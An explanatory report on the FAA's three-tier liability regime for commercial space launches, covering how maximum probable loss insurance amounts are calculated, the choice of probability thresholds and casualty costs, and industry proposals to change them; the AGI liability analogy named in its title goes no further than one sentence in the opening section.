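# Maximum probable loss insurance and federal risk-sharing in commercial space launch, and their use as a model for AGI operator liability

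## The three tiers of launch liability and why Congress created them

Since 1988 the United States has divided the cost of a commercial rocket accident among three payers. A company that launches under a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must insure against claims from the public, up to an amount the FAA calculates. The federal government may pay claims above that amount, up to a cap, if Congress approves the money. Whoever is legally responsible pays the rest. Congress designed the scheme for a young industry whose worst accidents were too large and too rare for ordinary insurance. The scheme is a candidate model for companies that train or run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly capable general-purpose AI systems, because they may pose a similar problem.

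Starship, the giant rocket that SpaceX launches from South Texas, exploded over the Caribbean during its seventh test flight in January 2025. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) describes how the company used tourists' videos from cruise ships and a beach resort to count and track the falling pieces. That explosion and the next Starship failure forced the FAA to close busy airspace with little or no warning. An earlier ProPublica investigation found that, in one case, an aircraft with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel.

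If debris had brought that aircraft down and killed all 283 people on board, the loss would have come to $849 million at the $3 million per death or serious injury that the FAA uses to set insurance requirements. Courts and settlements would determine the actual sum, which could be much higher or lower. SpaceX would probably have held $500 million of insurance, the amount the FAA required for the ninth flight later that year, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval On Condition Of $500 Million*. The table splits that loss, and a much larger one, among the three tiers. It uses a federal cap of about $3 billion, the figure the FAA gave Congress in 2016, though inflation has raised the cap since.

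| Tier | Who pays | Claims of $849 million | Claims of $5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | SpaceX's insurers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Second | The United States, if Congress appropriates the money | $349 million | about $3 billion |
| Third | Whoever is legally liable, most likely SpaceX | nothing | about $1.5 billion |

If Congress refused to appropriate anything, the second-tier share would also land on the liable party.

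### What the terms mean

The 1988 scheme mostly leaves courts to decide who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The scheme determines where the money comes from once a claim succeeds, so the families in the example would still have to win their case or reach a settlement.

An insurance limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. To indemnify someone is to promise to pay their liability. Officials and companies routinely call the second tier "indemnification", but the commitment in the law is weaker than that word suggests, because payment depends on a later vote in Congress.

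The licensee is the company that holds the FAA licence for a launch or a reentry. A third party is, roughly, anyone who is not taking part. The *Commercial Space Launch Act Amendments of 1988* exclude the licensee, its customers, the contractors and subcontractors of either, and the United States and its contractors involved in the launch. An airline passenger under the flight path is therefore a third party, but a company whose satellite burns up on the rocket is not. FAA regulations also treat government personnel who support the launch as third parties, because federal law forbids agencies to take on open-ended liabilities that Congress has not funded.

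The maximum probable loss (MPL) is the greatest dollar loss that the FAA can reasonably expect from a launch. The regulations count a loss to the public as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million per launch. For losses to government property, or to government personnel involved in the launch, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. The FAA estimates these probabilities by simulating thousands of accidents. Larger losses are possible, but the licensee does not have to insure against them.

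### The figures in the statute

The licensee must carry two separate amounts of coverage, one for third-party claims and one for damage to federal property, each based on its own MPL. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*, the FAA cannot require more than $500 million for third-party claims or $100 million for government property. If the world insurance market offers less at reasonable cost, the lower figure applies. The policy must also protect the government, the customers and the contractors on both sides, at no cost to the government.

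The FAA normally sets different insurance amounts for work on the ground and for flight. An earlier Starship licence required $548 million in all, including $500 million for the launch itself, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX's Starship No Longer Fully Reusable, Requires $548 Million Insurance Coverage*. That $500 million is the ceiling for flight cover, so the FAA could not ask for more even if it calculated a larger loss.

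The second tier covers up to $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, above the required third-party insurance. Under the same title of the U.S. Code, it excludes harm from the licensee's wilful misconduct. It also does not apply to government property. The United States instead gives up its claim for damage to that property above the insured amount and absorbs the loss.

Congress indexed the federal cap to inflation but not the $500 million ceiling on the licensee's own insurance. By 2016 the cap had roughly doubled in dollar terms, while the ceiling had lost about half its real value. For the riskiest rockets, this has shifted more of the risk to taxpayers without a vote in Congress. The Secretary of Transportation is authorized by statute to propose new ceilings, but the Code still contains the 1988 figures.

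An experimental permit is a lighter authorisation than a licence, meant mainly for test flights of reusable suborbital rockets. The insurance rule in federal regulations (eCFR) applies to both permittees and licensees, but the federal tier covers only licensees. If claims from an accident exceed a permittee's insurance, liability passes straight to the third tier and the permittee owes the remainder.

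### Why Congress acted in 1988

For decades, space launches were government work. NASA and the Air Force bought rockets from contractors and agreed to indemnify them, and the government bore the damage to its own property. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 opened launching to private companies. It required the Department of Transportation to set an insurance amount for each licence, without explaining how, and left launchers liable for everything above that amount. The FAA's *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002), a study that Congress ordered, describes the result as exposure to the maximum *possible* loss. Four years after the Act, the department had not issued any launch licences.

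Part of the problem was the terms for using government launch sites, which the companies needed. The Air Force's model agreement made the launch company take on third-party liability up to the maximum insurance it could buy, and reserved the government's right to recover the government's own losses from the company. The Air Force later softened the agreement. By then, executives from large and small launch firms had told Congress in hearings in 1987 and 1988 that they had to "bet the company" on every launch or stay out of the market.

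The American companies also pointed to their foreign competitors. Arianespace, backed by the European Space Agency, had taken most of the commercial satellite business while the Space Shuttle was grounded after the *Challenger* accident of 1986. Soviet and Chinese launchers were competing too, and the governments behind all these rockets accepted liability for them. The American companies asked for terms similar to those NASA had given its Shuttle customers. The owner of a single payload typically bought $500 million of liability insurance, NASA could indemnify it above that amount, and all parties to the flight waived claims against one another. Congress set the ceiling on third-party insurance at the same $500 million.

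Insurers also had too few launches to price the risk reliably, and this is the part of the history that applies best to other industries. A car insurer can set a price because accidents are numerous and their average cost barely changes from year to year. Forecasters in 1988 expected 20 to 30 internationally competed launches a year. Alexander & Alexander, an insurance broker, testified that with so few events nobody could spread the risk or price it steadily. The Reagan administration's alternative, which combined an industry insurance pool with a limit on non-economic damages such as pain and suffering, failed for a similar reason. Critics replied that there were too few launch companies to fill a pool.

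The administration testified against the bill in both chambers. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, asked why launch companies deserved a protection that other American industries did not have. Some insurers argued that the $500 million ceiling would stunt the market's growth, put more risk on taxpayers and discourage launch companies from buying extra cover even at a fair price. Joel Greenberg, president of the consultancy Princeton Synergetics, told the House that indemnification alone had no bearing on international competition, because foreign governments supported their launch providers in so many other ways.

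Greenberg's point has held up fairly well. When the FAA revisited the question in 2002, it judged that too many factors affected competitiveness to quantify the federal tier's contribution. The insurability argument looks stronger, at least for the market of 1988, when launch cover was scarce, expensive and too small for the exposure. Congress relied on both arguments. In its formal findings in the 1988 act, it emphasized competitiveness and American leadership in aerospace, while a later finding, reproduced by the legal database Justia, refers to protecting companies from "uninsurable levels of liability". To meet the administration's objections, Congress limited the federal tier to five years instead of the ten first proposed.

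### The treaty behind the insurance

The United States would owe money for some launch accidents even if it had never offered to help the industry. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country is internationally liable for damage done by objects that it launches or pays others to launch, and by objects launched from its territory or facilities. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight, so the injured country need not show that anyone was careless. For damage in orbit, liability depends on fault.

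Starship lifts off from Texas, so the United States is a launching state whoever owns the rocket. If debris had killed foreign passengers over the Caribbean, their governments could have claimed directly against the United States. A Texas resident with a broken window has no claim under the treaties, which cover only damage to other countries and their people.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), lists these treaty obligations among the motives for the 1988 act. They also explain why the licensee's first-tier insurance must protect the government, which may be the one that receives the claim. Up to the insured amount, a private insurer pays what the country owes under the treaty, and the taxpayer pays nothing. The federal cap limits what the United States will pay on a licensee's behalf, but a domestic statute cannot reduce what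 the country owes to another state. If a very large accident had foreign victims, the Treasury could therefore have to pay part of the third-tier losses.

### Where the regime stands now

Congress first authorized the federal tier for five years and has extended it repeatedly since. The most recent extension, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, moved the expiry date from 30 September 2025 to 30 September 2028, as SpaceNews reported when negotiators released the text. Under the 1988 act, a company that applied for a licence before the deadline kept the federal tier for launches under that licence, even after the deadline passed. The deadline applied only to the federal payments, and the act set no end date for the duty to insure.

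No claim is known to have reached the second tier. The FAA wrote in 2002 that no commercial launch had yet challenged the regime, and its later report to Congress, from 2016 or soon after, recorded no third-party casualties from any launch or reentry. In April 2023, the first full Starship test broke windows and damaged cars in the town of Port Isabel, according to *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*, a commentary by the law firm Taft.

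A larger dispute is now in the courts. Popa (2026), in *80 Texas residents are suing SpaceX, saying rocket launches are literally destroying*, reported a class action over cracked foundations, burst pipes and warped floors near the launch site. Law360's *Texas Homeowners Say SpaceX Stalling In Rocket Noise Suit* describes a suit of this kind in which the homeowners have asked a federal judge to refuse SpaceX's request to pause discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Such claims are very unlikely to draw on federal money. Eighty plaintiffs would need more than $6 million each to pass $500 million, and although a class action can grow, it would have to grow enormously to reach that total. The statute also adds up claims separately for each launch, so damage that built up over many flights would count against many separate limits.

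The clean record rests on a small number of flights. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FAA licensed about 676 launches and reentries between 1989 and fiscal year 2023, nearly half of them in the last five years of that period. The United States accounted for 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025, according to Transportation Department figures cited by Novelly (2026) in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*. The government wants 1,000 launches a year by 2030 and 10,000 by 2035. Grush (2026) reported in *SpaceX Plan to Launch 456 Starships a Year in Texas Under Review* that SpaceX alone has proposed hundreds a year from a single site.

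Those targets matter for the second tier because the MPL threshold applies to each launch separately. If every licensee insured up to its full MPL, the chance that third-party claims would exceed the first tier at least once in a year would be at most about 1 in 46,000 with 217 launches and about 1 in 1,000 with 10,000 launches. Any rocket whose MPL exceeds the $500 million ceiling raises that chance, because its insurance covers less than its MPL.

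## Calculating the maximum probable loss

The FAA calculates the MPL from data supplied by the company planning the launch. From the early 1990s until April 2015, its analysts estimated the number of people that falling debris would hit and converted that number to a dollar amount. Since then they have read the MPL off a curve built from simulated accidents.

### From application to determination

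Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (2006), the applicant starts the procedure by sending the FAA a request that describes the mission, including the trajectory, the orbit, when the stages separate and where they should come down. The request also describes the rocket and its propellants, any toxic or radioactive material in the payload, and the flight safety system, the equipment that ends a flight when the rocket strays from its planned path.

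The applicant supplies the planned trajectory at one-second intervals and the sideways deviation that normal variation could produce. Much of the remaining data concerns failure. For a guided rocket, the applicant provides tumble-turn data, which show how the rocket would veer off course if an engine nozzle pointed the wrong way, for failures at intervals of two to four seconds. The applicant also estimates how many fragments would fall if the safety system destroyed the rocket, and how strongly air resistance would slow them.

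Finally, the applicant lists accident scenarios, assigns a probability to each, and estimates the risk to the public, government personnel and government property. The applicant therefore supplies failure probabilities to the agency that decides how much insurance the applicant must buy.

The applicant lists each hazardous ground operation, such as fuelling the rocket or assembling its solid motors, and identifies the building, the neighbouring facilities at risk, and the largest number of government personnel and outsiders within reach of an accident. A company that has already been through the process can certify that its earlier data still apply, and the FAA can waive individual items.

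The FAA must issue its determination within 90 days of receiving the request and all required information. Before it writes an insurance amount into a licence, it consults the federal agencies taking part in the launch or with people or property at risk. If that consultation may delay the determination, the FAA must tell the applicant. The applicant must promptly report any change in its data, and the FAA can revise the figure until the licensed activity ends.

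The FAA separates ground work from flight because accidents in the two phases can have very different consequences. The boundary between the phases varies by licence. Under the FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License No. VOL 23 129 Rev. 2* (2024), which covers Starship, the pre-flight phase begins when SpaceX starts installing the automatic flight termination system's explosives. Flight begins when the first stage ignites for an intended liftoff. For Falcon 9, SpaceX's medium-sized rocket, pre-flight operations at Kennedy Space Center begin earlier, when the rocket arrives there. The FAA sets no separate value for work after a reentry vehicle lands, because that work is brief.

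### The overlay method

The older calculation, known as the overlay method, needed only a few steps, which the FAA later set out for Congress. Analysts estimated the area in which debris from a breakup would kill or seriously injure anyone without shelter. They combined that area with the population density of the places exposed to the hazard, which gave a number of casualties. In the launch area they applied a factor of 1.5 to allow for secondary effects such as fires and collapsing buildings. They then valued each casualty at $3 million, a figure chosen in the 1980s, and set property damage at half the total cost of the casualties. For the launch area, the whole method fits on one line:

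MPL = debris area × population density × 1.5 × $3 million × 1.5

The first 1.5 allows for secondary effects, and the second adds property damage. Each casualty therefore added $4.5 million to the MPL.

The FAA's old figures seem to reflect that arithmetic. The FAA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements as Determined by the Maximum Probable Loss (MPL) Process* (2016) lists amounts for Atlas V, a large rocket that flew with different numbers of solid boosters. For flights from Cape Canaveral, based on studies dated 2006 and 2007, the FAA required $45 million with no boosters, $112.5 million with one, $193.5 million with two and $261 million with three. The MPL rose with each booster because more boosters mean more debris. Dividing the four amounts by $4.5 million gives exactly 10, 25, 43 and 58 casualties.

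The method was simple and tended to produce high MPLs, which limited the government's exposure. But the FAA conceded that the results did not always match the actual risk of a launch, and that the method worked poorly for reentries and for small rockets in remote areas. One likely reason is that the steps above did not include the probability of failure, even though the regulations already defined the MPL by a probability threshold. A rocket that failed on one flight in ten would have received the same MPL as one that failed on one in a thousand if both scattered the same debris over the same population.

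### The risk profile method

In 2003 the FAA asked ACTA, a contractor, to look for a more rigorous approach. Research continued until 2012 as money allowed, and in 2014 the FAA commissioned ACTA to finish the job. The new method became routine in January 2016. It produces a risk profile, a curve that shows how likely an accident is to cause at least a given number of casualties. An analyst builds one as follows:

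1. Take each moment at which the rocket could fail and each way it could behave afterwards, and assign a probability to every combination.
2. Simulate the accident with a physical model that predicts where each fragment lands or explodes.
3. Work out whether each impact harms anyone, using separate assumptions for people in the open and people inside buildings, and record a whole number of casualties for that accident.
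4. Add up the probabilities of all the accidents with the same number of casualties. The result is a histogram, with one bar for exactly one casualty, another for exactly two, and so on.
5. Starting from the largest number of casualties, add the bars together one at a time. The running total is the probability of at least that many casualties.
6. Find the largest number of casualties whose running total still meets the threshold, and multiply it by $3 million.

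The whole numbers in step 3 matter because the FAA uses a different measure to decide whether a launch is safe enough to license: expected casualties, the average number per launch. Two launches can have the same average but very different worst cases.

Suppose a single fragment could hit any one of 100 houses, each with one person inside, and the probability is 1 in a million for each house. The average is one casualty per 10,000 launches. If the same 100 people were all in one hall, and the fragment had a 1 in a million chance of hitting it and injuring everyone, the average would be the same, but the MPL would rise from $3 million to $300 million. ACTA therefore had to work out how to model the clustering of people. It also had to find a way to produce an accurate curve without using too much computer time.

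The two measures are still closely related. The area under the risk profile equals the expected casualties, and both calculations use much of the same data on trajectories, failures and population. The FAA therefore judged the extra work for applicants to be small, even though the method needs more data and more of FAA analysts' time than the overlay method.

Property damage has its own curve. The model can handle only generic buildings, such as typical houses and shops, so analysts assess launch pads and other specialised structures case by case. The simulations generally leave out some hazards, including toxic releases. The FAA has estimated that casualties, rather than property damage, determine about 80% of the third-party insurance requirements for flight and nearly all of those for pre-flight work. These estimates appear in *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee*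 (2024), a report by a committee of launch companies, insurers and other specialists that the FAA had asked for advice on its insurance rules.

In step 6, the public's threshold of 1 in 10 million also applies to third-party property. The 1 in 100,000 threshold for government personnel also covers neighbouring operations personnel, who work on other activities near the launch. An accident with a probability of 1 in a million can therefore raise the MPL if it would hit a town, but not if it would hit only government staff at the launch site.

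For the separate MPL that covers government property, the FAA counts federal facilities on or next to the launch range and tracking stations further along the flight path. It values them at today's replacement cost and leaves out the cost of interrupted operations. Federal property anywhere else counts as third-party property. The FAA also excludes movable items, such as government satellites awaiting launch, because the government could have kept them out of the danger area. It nevertheless holds that the government can claim on the licensee's policy if an accident damages them. The Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee objected that this contradicts an earlier FAA rule, and warned that insurers might refuse to pay for property that the MPL excludes.

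### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, ignores property damage, and assumes a rocket with only four possible accidents that would hurt anyone. The first two columns of the table are the histogram, and the third is the risk profile.

| Casualties | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of at least this many | Loss at $3 million each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million |
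| 10 | 9 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $30 million |
| 30 | 9 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | $90 million |
| 300 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | $900 million |

Each entry in the third column is the probability of that row's outcome plus the probabilities of all worse outcomes. No outcome is worse than 300 casualties, so the probability of at least 300 is just the probability of exactly 300, or 1 in 100 million. Adding the 9 in 100 million for exactly 30 casualties gives 10 in 100 million, or 1 in 10 million, for at least 30.

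At the threshold of 1 in 10 million, the curve stands at 30 casualties, so the MPL is $90 million.

Expected casualties come from the second column. Over a million launches, the rocket would cause on average 9 casualties in the smallest accidents, 9 in the 10-casualty accidents, 2.7 in the 30-casualty accidents and 3 in the largest ones, for a total of 23.7.

The 300-casualty accident would cost $900 million, ten times the insured amount, but it does not change the MPL. If it killed or injured 3,000 people instead, the loss would be $9 billion and the MPL would still be $90 million, although expected casualties would roughly double, to 51 per million launches. The MPL is one point on the curve and does not measure the size of the losses beyond it, so anyone who might have to pay those losses needs the rest of the curve.

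Near the threshold, by contrast, small changes in probability can have very large effects. If the 300-casualty accident had a probability of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100 million, it would meet the threshold and the MPL would jump from $90 million to $900 million. The statutory ceiling would then limit the insurance to $500 million. There have been far too few launches to check a probability that small against experience, so the result depends on the quality of the model and the failure probabilities used in it.

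The insured amount is also far larger than the average loss. In the original example, third-party losses average about $71 per launch, of which about $8 lies above the MPL. The insurance covers accidents that almost never happen, and its price has to reflect much more than the average claim.

### The software behind the figures

The FAA relies mainly on two programs, of which the Range Risk Analysis Tool (RRAT) is the more detailed. The Air Force, Army, Navy and NASA also use it to assess the danger that launches and reentries pose to the public. It accounts for the failing rocket's behaviour, debris, explosions, and the number and location of people at risk. It was originally designed for ordinary safety analysis, so the FAA had to have it modified to handle extreme events and property damage.

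The FAA wrote the second program, the Risk Estimator Sub-orbital and Orbital Launch Vehicle and Entry (RESOLVE), itself in 2006, originally to estimate the risk from amateur rockets. RESOLVE is less capable than RRAT but much faster. The FAA uses it for reentries, thinly populated launch areas, and regions that a rocket only passes over on its way to orbit, where great detail would add little. In 2015 the FAA hired NASA to verify the software, which required the FAA to write formal requirements and a user's guide. NASA delivered its final report in August 2016.

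The FAA told the Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee that no single tool directly produces the final maximum probable loss (MPL) value. Analysts combine several calculations, each suited to a particular group of people or property, such as staff close to the pad, buildings near it, the public outside the site, and populations far along the flight path. For valuable property near the pad, they often need only the probability of an impact and data on the structure, and sometimes one such property is the only important contributor to the MPL. They build a full risk profile when they need more precision.

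The FAA's maximum probable loss (MPL) figures are hard for outsiders to reproduce. The committee asked for full access to reports by ARCTOS, the contractor that extended RRAT to calculate risk profiles, and the FAA refused without explaining why. Launch companies on the committee wanted to estimate their own MPLs before applying, so that they could compare launch sites and adjust their designs. The committee also said that few people inside the FAA can run the tools and interpret the results, which could become a bottleneck as the number of launches grows. It recommended that the FAA publish a guide to the calculation and train companies to use RRAT or RESOLVE themselves. Companies have an interest in lower figures, so the FAA should check their calculations, but that interest does not justify withholding the method.

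### What licensees have actually had to insure

The Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee reported that MPLs are often around $100 million, but the required amounts that the FAA sets in individual licence orders vary widely around that figure. The table below gives third-party amounts for SpaceX launches. The Starship figures come from the March 2024 licence. The Kennedy Space Center figures come from the FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License Number LLO 19-110 (Rev 4)* (2024), and those for neighbouring Cape Canaveral come from the FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License Number LLO 18-105 (Rev 6)* (2023). Falcon Heavy is a larger version of Falcon 9, and Dragon 2 is SpaceX's capsule for astronauts and cargo.

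| Launch | Site | Flight | Pre-flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starship | Boca Chica, Texas | $500 million | $48 million |
| Falcon Heavy with the EchoStar XXIV/Jupiter 3 satellite | Kennedy | $500 million | $18 million |
| Falcon Heavy with the Arabsat-6A satellite | Kennedy | $180 million | $18 million |
| Falcon 9 with OneWeb internet satellites | Kennedy | $180 million | $18 million |
| Falcon 9 with a crewed Dragon 2, booster returning to land | Kennedy | $160 million | $134 million |
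| Falcon 9 with a crewed Dragon 2, booster not returning to land | Kennedy | $70 million | $235 million |
| Falcon 9 with a satellite bound for geosynchronous orbit | Kennedy | $53 million | $18 million |
| Falcon 9, missions without a special category | Cape Canaveral | $86 million | $12 million |

The insurance requirements for Starship and the EchoStar mission both reach the $500 million ceiling, as did the FAA's January 2023 requirement for a Falcon 9 launch of OneWeb satellites from Cape Canaveral. Because of the ceiling, the MPL behind each order could be anything from about $500 million to several billion. If casualties alone accounted for the loss, an accident would have to kill or seriously injure at least 167 people to reach the ceiling.

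The $100 million ceiling on insurance for government property applies much more often. At Cape Canaveral it applied to every Falcon 9 flight in the 2023 order except a group of NASA cargo missions, for which SpaceX had to carry $92 million of coverage. At Kennedy it applied to all Falcon Heavy flights and several kinds of Falcon 9 mission. The Starship order sets no amount for government property. SpaceX launches that rocket from its own site, and the requirement covers property at federal ranges.

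Other companies' amounts also vary widely. The FAA required $274 million for flights of Vulcan Centaur, a large rocket operated by United Launch Alliance. It set a single amount of $150 million for both ground operations and flights of New Shepard, Blue Origin's suborbital tourist rocket. The small launch company ABL needed $45 million for flights from Alaska, according to the FAA's *License Number VOL 22-125*.

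The rocket's size explains only part of this. The same Dragon 2 mission needs more than twice as much flight insurance if the booster flies back to land, presumably because it passes closer to people. In the 2016 list, the FAA required $10 million for Zenit-3SL, a large rocket that launched from the Pacific Ocean, far from any town. Reentry can also require more insurance than launch. The FAA's *License Order No. RLO 20-007A (Rev 4)* required $390 million for each Dragon 2 reentry, down from $420 million before July 2021, while the launch required $70 million or $160 million.

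Comparisons over time are less reliable. The first version of Dragon needed only $33 million in coverage for reentry, but that figure came from a 2011 study, when the FAA still used the overlay method, and the capsule landed in the Pacific rather than in the Atlantic or the Gulf of Mexico. In its 2016 list, the FAA warns against assuming that similar launches today would have similar MPLs, because many of the older values came from cruder methods. Even the recent orders may no longer reflect current requirements, because the FAA announced in March 2026 that SpaceX and United Launch Alliance had to move Falcon, Dragon and Vulcan to a newer type of licence by 9 March.

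Some changes in the required amounts are unrelated to the switch of method. Two months after it required $500 million for one OneWeb launch from Cape Canaveral, the FAA required $180 million for the next, on the same kind of rocket from the same site. At Kennedy, the pre-flight amount for NASA cargo missions with Dragon 2 rose from $54 million in December 2020 to $114 million a year later, and to $220 million in January 2023, according to the FAA's revision history. The orders don't include the calculations, so a reader cannot tell whether the FAA had changed its estimate of the number of people at risk, the probability of failure or the strength of an explosion. The Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee asked the FAA to tell each licensee which factors contribute most to its MPL, with a breakdown, and to publish anonymised data on industry-wide trends.

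## Choosing the probability threshold and the cost of a casualty

The probability threshold and the cost of a casualty turn a finished risk profile into an insurance requirement. Officials chose both numbers, and better simulations would not produce either. The threshold is part of the regulations, so changing it takes a formal rulemaking. The $3 million casualty cost is only FAA practice, since eCFR's *Determination of maximum probable loss*, the rule on calculating that loss, does not specify a figure.

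In 2015, Congress ordered a review of the method and told the FAA to make sure that the government was not exposed to greater costs than intended and that launch companies did not have to buy more insurance than necessary. Changing either the probability threshold or the casualty cost helps with one of those aims but works against the other.

### Why the agency settled on 1 in 10 million

The agency explained its threshold in a Federal Register notice (1996), which proposed writing the figure it already used into regulation. It argued that safety rules at the federal launch ranges, the only launch sites at the time, were so strict that the chance of a launch injuring a member of the public should be no greater than about 1 in 1 million. If the threshold were also 1 in 1 million, no loss to the public would count as reasonably expected. The MPL would then be zero, and launch companies would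 need no liability insurance.

The agency did not believe Congress had wanted this. It read the law as requiring a "reasonable and measurable" amount of insurance, and it chose a threshold of 1 in 10 million because that produced such an amount.

The agency chose the threshold by working backwards from the result. This was partly excusable, because Congress had required insurance against "probable" losses without defining how probable. But the threshold was never an estimate of how much risk taxpayers or launch companies ought to carry. The agency judged the resulting insurance amounts from experience, and found that they were reasonable, stayed within the statutory ceiling and protected the government adequately.

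The threshold of 1 in 100,000 for government property and personnel has a different basis. The agency expected federal ranges to suffer some damage because they exist for hazardous work, and it thought that staff who take part in launches accept more danger than the public does. It suggested that this acceptance of risk might also partly explain why Congress set a lower ceiling on insurance for government property.

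Both thresholds were originally approximate. The agency wrote "on the order of" one in ten million because it had difficulty setting precise bounds on such remote risks, and the phrase was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). The current definition in the eCFR drops the phrase and requires a probability of "no less than one in ten million".

The FAA made the rule final in 1998. Spaceport Florida Authority, then preparing to operate a launch site, had warned that the proposal would raise insurance levels and make American launches more expensive. The agency replied in *Financial Responsibility Requirements for Licensed Launch Activities* (1998) that it already used the method, so requirements would not necessarily go up.

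### The case for 1 in 1 million

In March 2024 the Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee advised the FAA to adopt a threshold of 1 in 1 million, which the agency had rejected in 1996. The committee calls this "lowering" the threshold, which is confusing because the change would raise the probability and lower the amount of insurance.

The committee objects that the FAA chose the 1 in 10 million threshold to make companies buy insurance and did not derive it from actuarial data, meaning statistics on past claims. It also thinks the old worry about a zero MPL no longer applies. When it asked the FAA what MPLs present-day missions would have at a threshold of 1 in 1 million, the agency answered that, under generalised assumptions, they were unlikely to be negligible.

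That answer removes the 1996 objection but undermines the committee's claim that the public faces so little risk. The agency had expected the MPL to vanish at a threshold of 1 in 1 million because it thought launches were safer than that. If today's MPLs would not vanish at that threshold, the FAA presumably models some launches as having at least a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a substantial loss. A rocket can easily carry that much risk and still pass a safety review. The invented rocket in the worked example causes 23.7 casualties per million launches on average, within the limit of 30 per million that the committee quotes from FAA guidance issued in 2000. Its chance of hurting at least one person is 1 in 100,000.

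The committee would also like the insurance threshold to match a safety rule, under which no individual member of the public may face more than a 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a casualty. It argues that because the government oversees launch safety, the government should carry the risk that remains under its rules. The committee concedes that the two probabilities are not identical. They can differ so widely that a limit on the risk to one person gives little guidance on how much insurance to hold for everyone. In the earlier example of a fragment that could hit any one of 100 houses, each resident faced a risk of 1 in 1 million, but the chance that somebody would be hurt was 1 in 10,000.

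The committee also cites the safety record as "some statistical justification" for the change. It counts about 1,000 US launches since 1986 with no injury to an uninvolved member of the public, and notes that third-party claims after failed launches have been a small fraction of the required insurance. This is very weak justification, because even if every launch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a bystander, a run of 1,000 launches without an injury would happen more than a third of the time. The record is compatible with a risk a thousand times higher than the threshold the committee wants.

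The committee has a better point about the method, which is that the FAA kept the same threshold when it switched to risk profiles. Regulators often add a margin to allow for a crude model and have reason to reduce it when the model improves. But the FAA did not choose its threshold of 1 in 10 million to allow for modelling error.

The committee also considers it unreasonable, and probably impossible, for the whole industry to buy $300 million to $400 million of cover per licence, and it fears that high MPLs would keep new companies out. The statute makes an exception for cover that the market does not sell at a reasonable cost, but this protects a small company only if the FAA is willing to use it. The committee reports that brokers have seen large MPLs imposed on small rockets.

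The change would move risk to the government. Even if every licensee insured up to its full MPL, the upper limit on the yearly chance that claims exceed the insurance would rise tenfold, to about 1 in 4,600 with 217 launches a year and about 1 in 100 with 10,000.

Of the committee's 29 voting members, 26 agreed with the report as written and none opposed it. Northrop Grumman had only editorial comments, the rocket company Astra abstained, and Ascendant, a spaceflight services company, objected to one definition. Ascendant wanted the MPL to exclude government astronauts, government customers and government staff involved in the launch.

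That near-unanimity is less impressive given who was voting. According to the member list, 15 were space companies, most of them launch or reentry operators such as SpaceX, Blue Origin and Rocket Lab. Four were insurers or brokers, three ran spaceports and two were trade associations. The rest included two law schools and the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit. No member represented taxpayers, who back the second tier, or people who live near launch sites. The insurers' votes do carry some weight, since a smaller requirement could reduce their business.

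### Guests near the launch pad

A launch company may want to invite astronauts' families, future customers or journalists to watch from inside a hazardous area. The current rules treat these guests as members of the public, so the FAA applies its 1 in 10 million threshold to them. An accident with a 1 in 1 million chance of injuring 50 of them could raise the MPL to $150 million, even if nobody outside the site were in danger.

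The committee wants the FAA to apply the 1 in 100,000 threshold for government personnel to such observers, provided they have knowingly accepted the risk. The calculation would then exclude the accident in this example. The committee points out that most of these guests have been briefed on the dangers and have explicitly accepted them.

The comparison with government staff is limited, though, because injured guests or their families may still sue, even if an agreement to accept danger may weaken their claims in court. The MPL is supposed to reflect what such claims would cost. Unless guests also give up their claims, the new threshold could reduce the insurance but not the claims on it, leaving guests and the public to compete for a smaller sum.

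The FAA has so far been cautious about allowing visitors at the pad during hazardous operations. In November 2020 a licensee asked to bring astronauts' families, officials and other people, and the agency agreed only to the families. After similar requests in 2021 it also admitted selected foreign government visitors and senior American officials with their support staff, but it expressly excluded customers and the press. In each case the licensee had to accept liability and carry enough insurance to cover the people present. The committee's proposal would give such visitors less weight in the insurance calculation, whereas the FAA had insisted that the insurance cover them.

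The passage on observers also appears to contain an error, probably because nobody updated it. It assigns the general public a threshold of 1 in 10 million, but the committee's main recommendation and its draft wording for the regulation both use 1 in 1 million.

### What a casualty costs

The $3 million figure was cautious when the government chose it. According to the FAA's *Report to Congress*, juries in the 1980s often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident, and the licensing office used three times that amount.

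Inflation has since removed much of the margin. The adjustment that roughly doubled the federal cap by 2016 would have raised a $3 million casualty cost to about $6 million, and prices have risen further since. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) pointed out in 2012 that the FAA had never updated the $3 million figure.

In the autumn of 2015 the FAA hired the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, to recommend a new value. No launch had ever injured a third party, so the Institute had no launch claims to study. Aviation claims would have been the natural substitute, but companies keep much of that data private. The best approach would have been to build a distribution of the amounts claimants receive, from small injury payments to the largest awards, but the Institute could not get access to a suitable database. Its research nevertheless suggested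 that the FAA should roughly double the $3 million.

Later figures support the same conclusion. The committee cites an average of $5.2 million per accidental death in American general aviation, which includes light aircraft, business jets and helicopters. It also mentions recent "nuclear" verdicts, exceptionally large jury awards that have made some aviation insurers more careful about aerospace liability.

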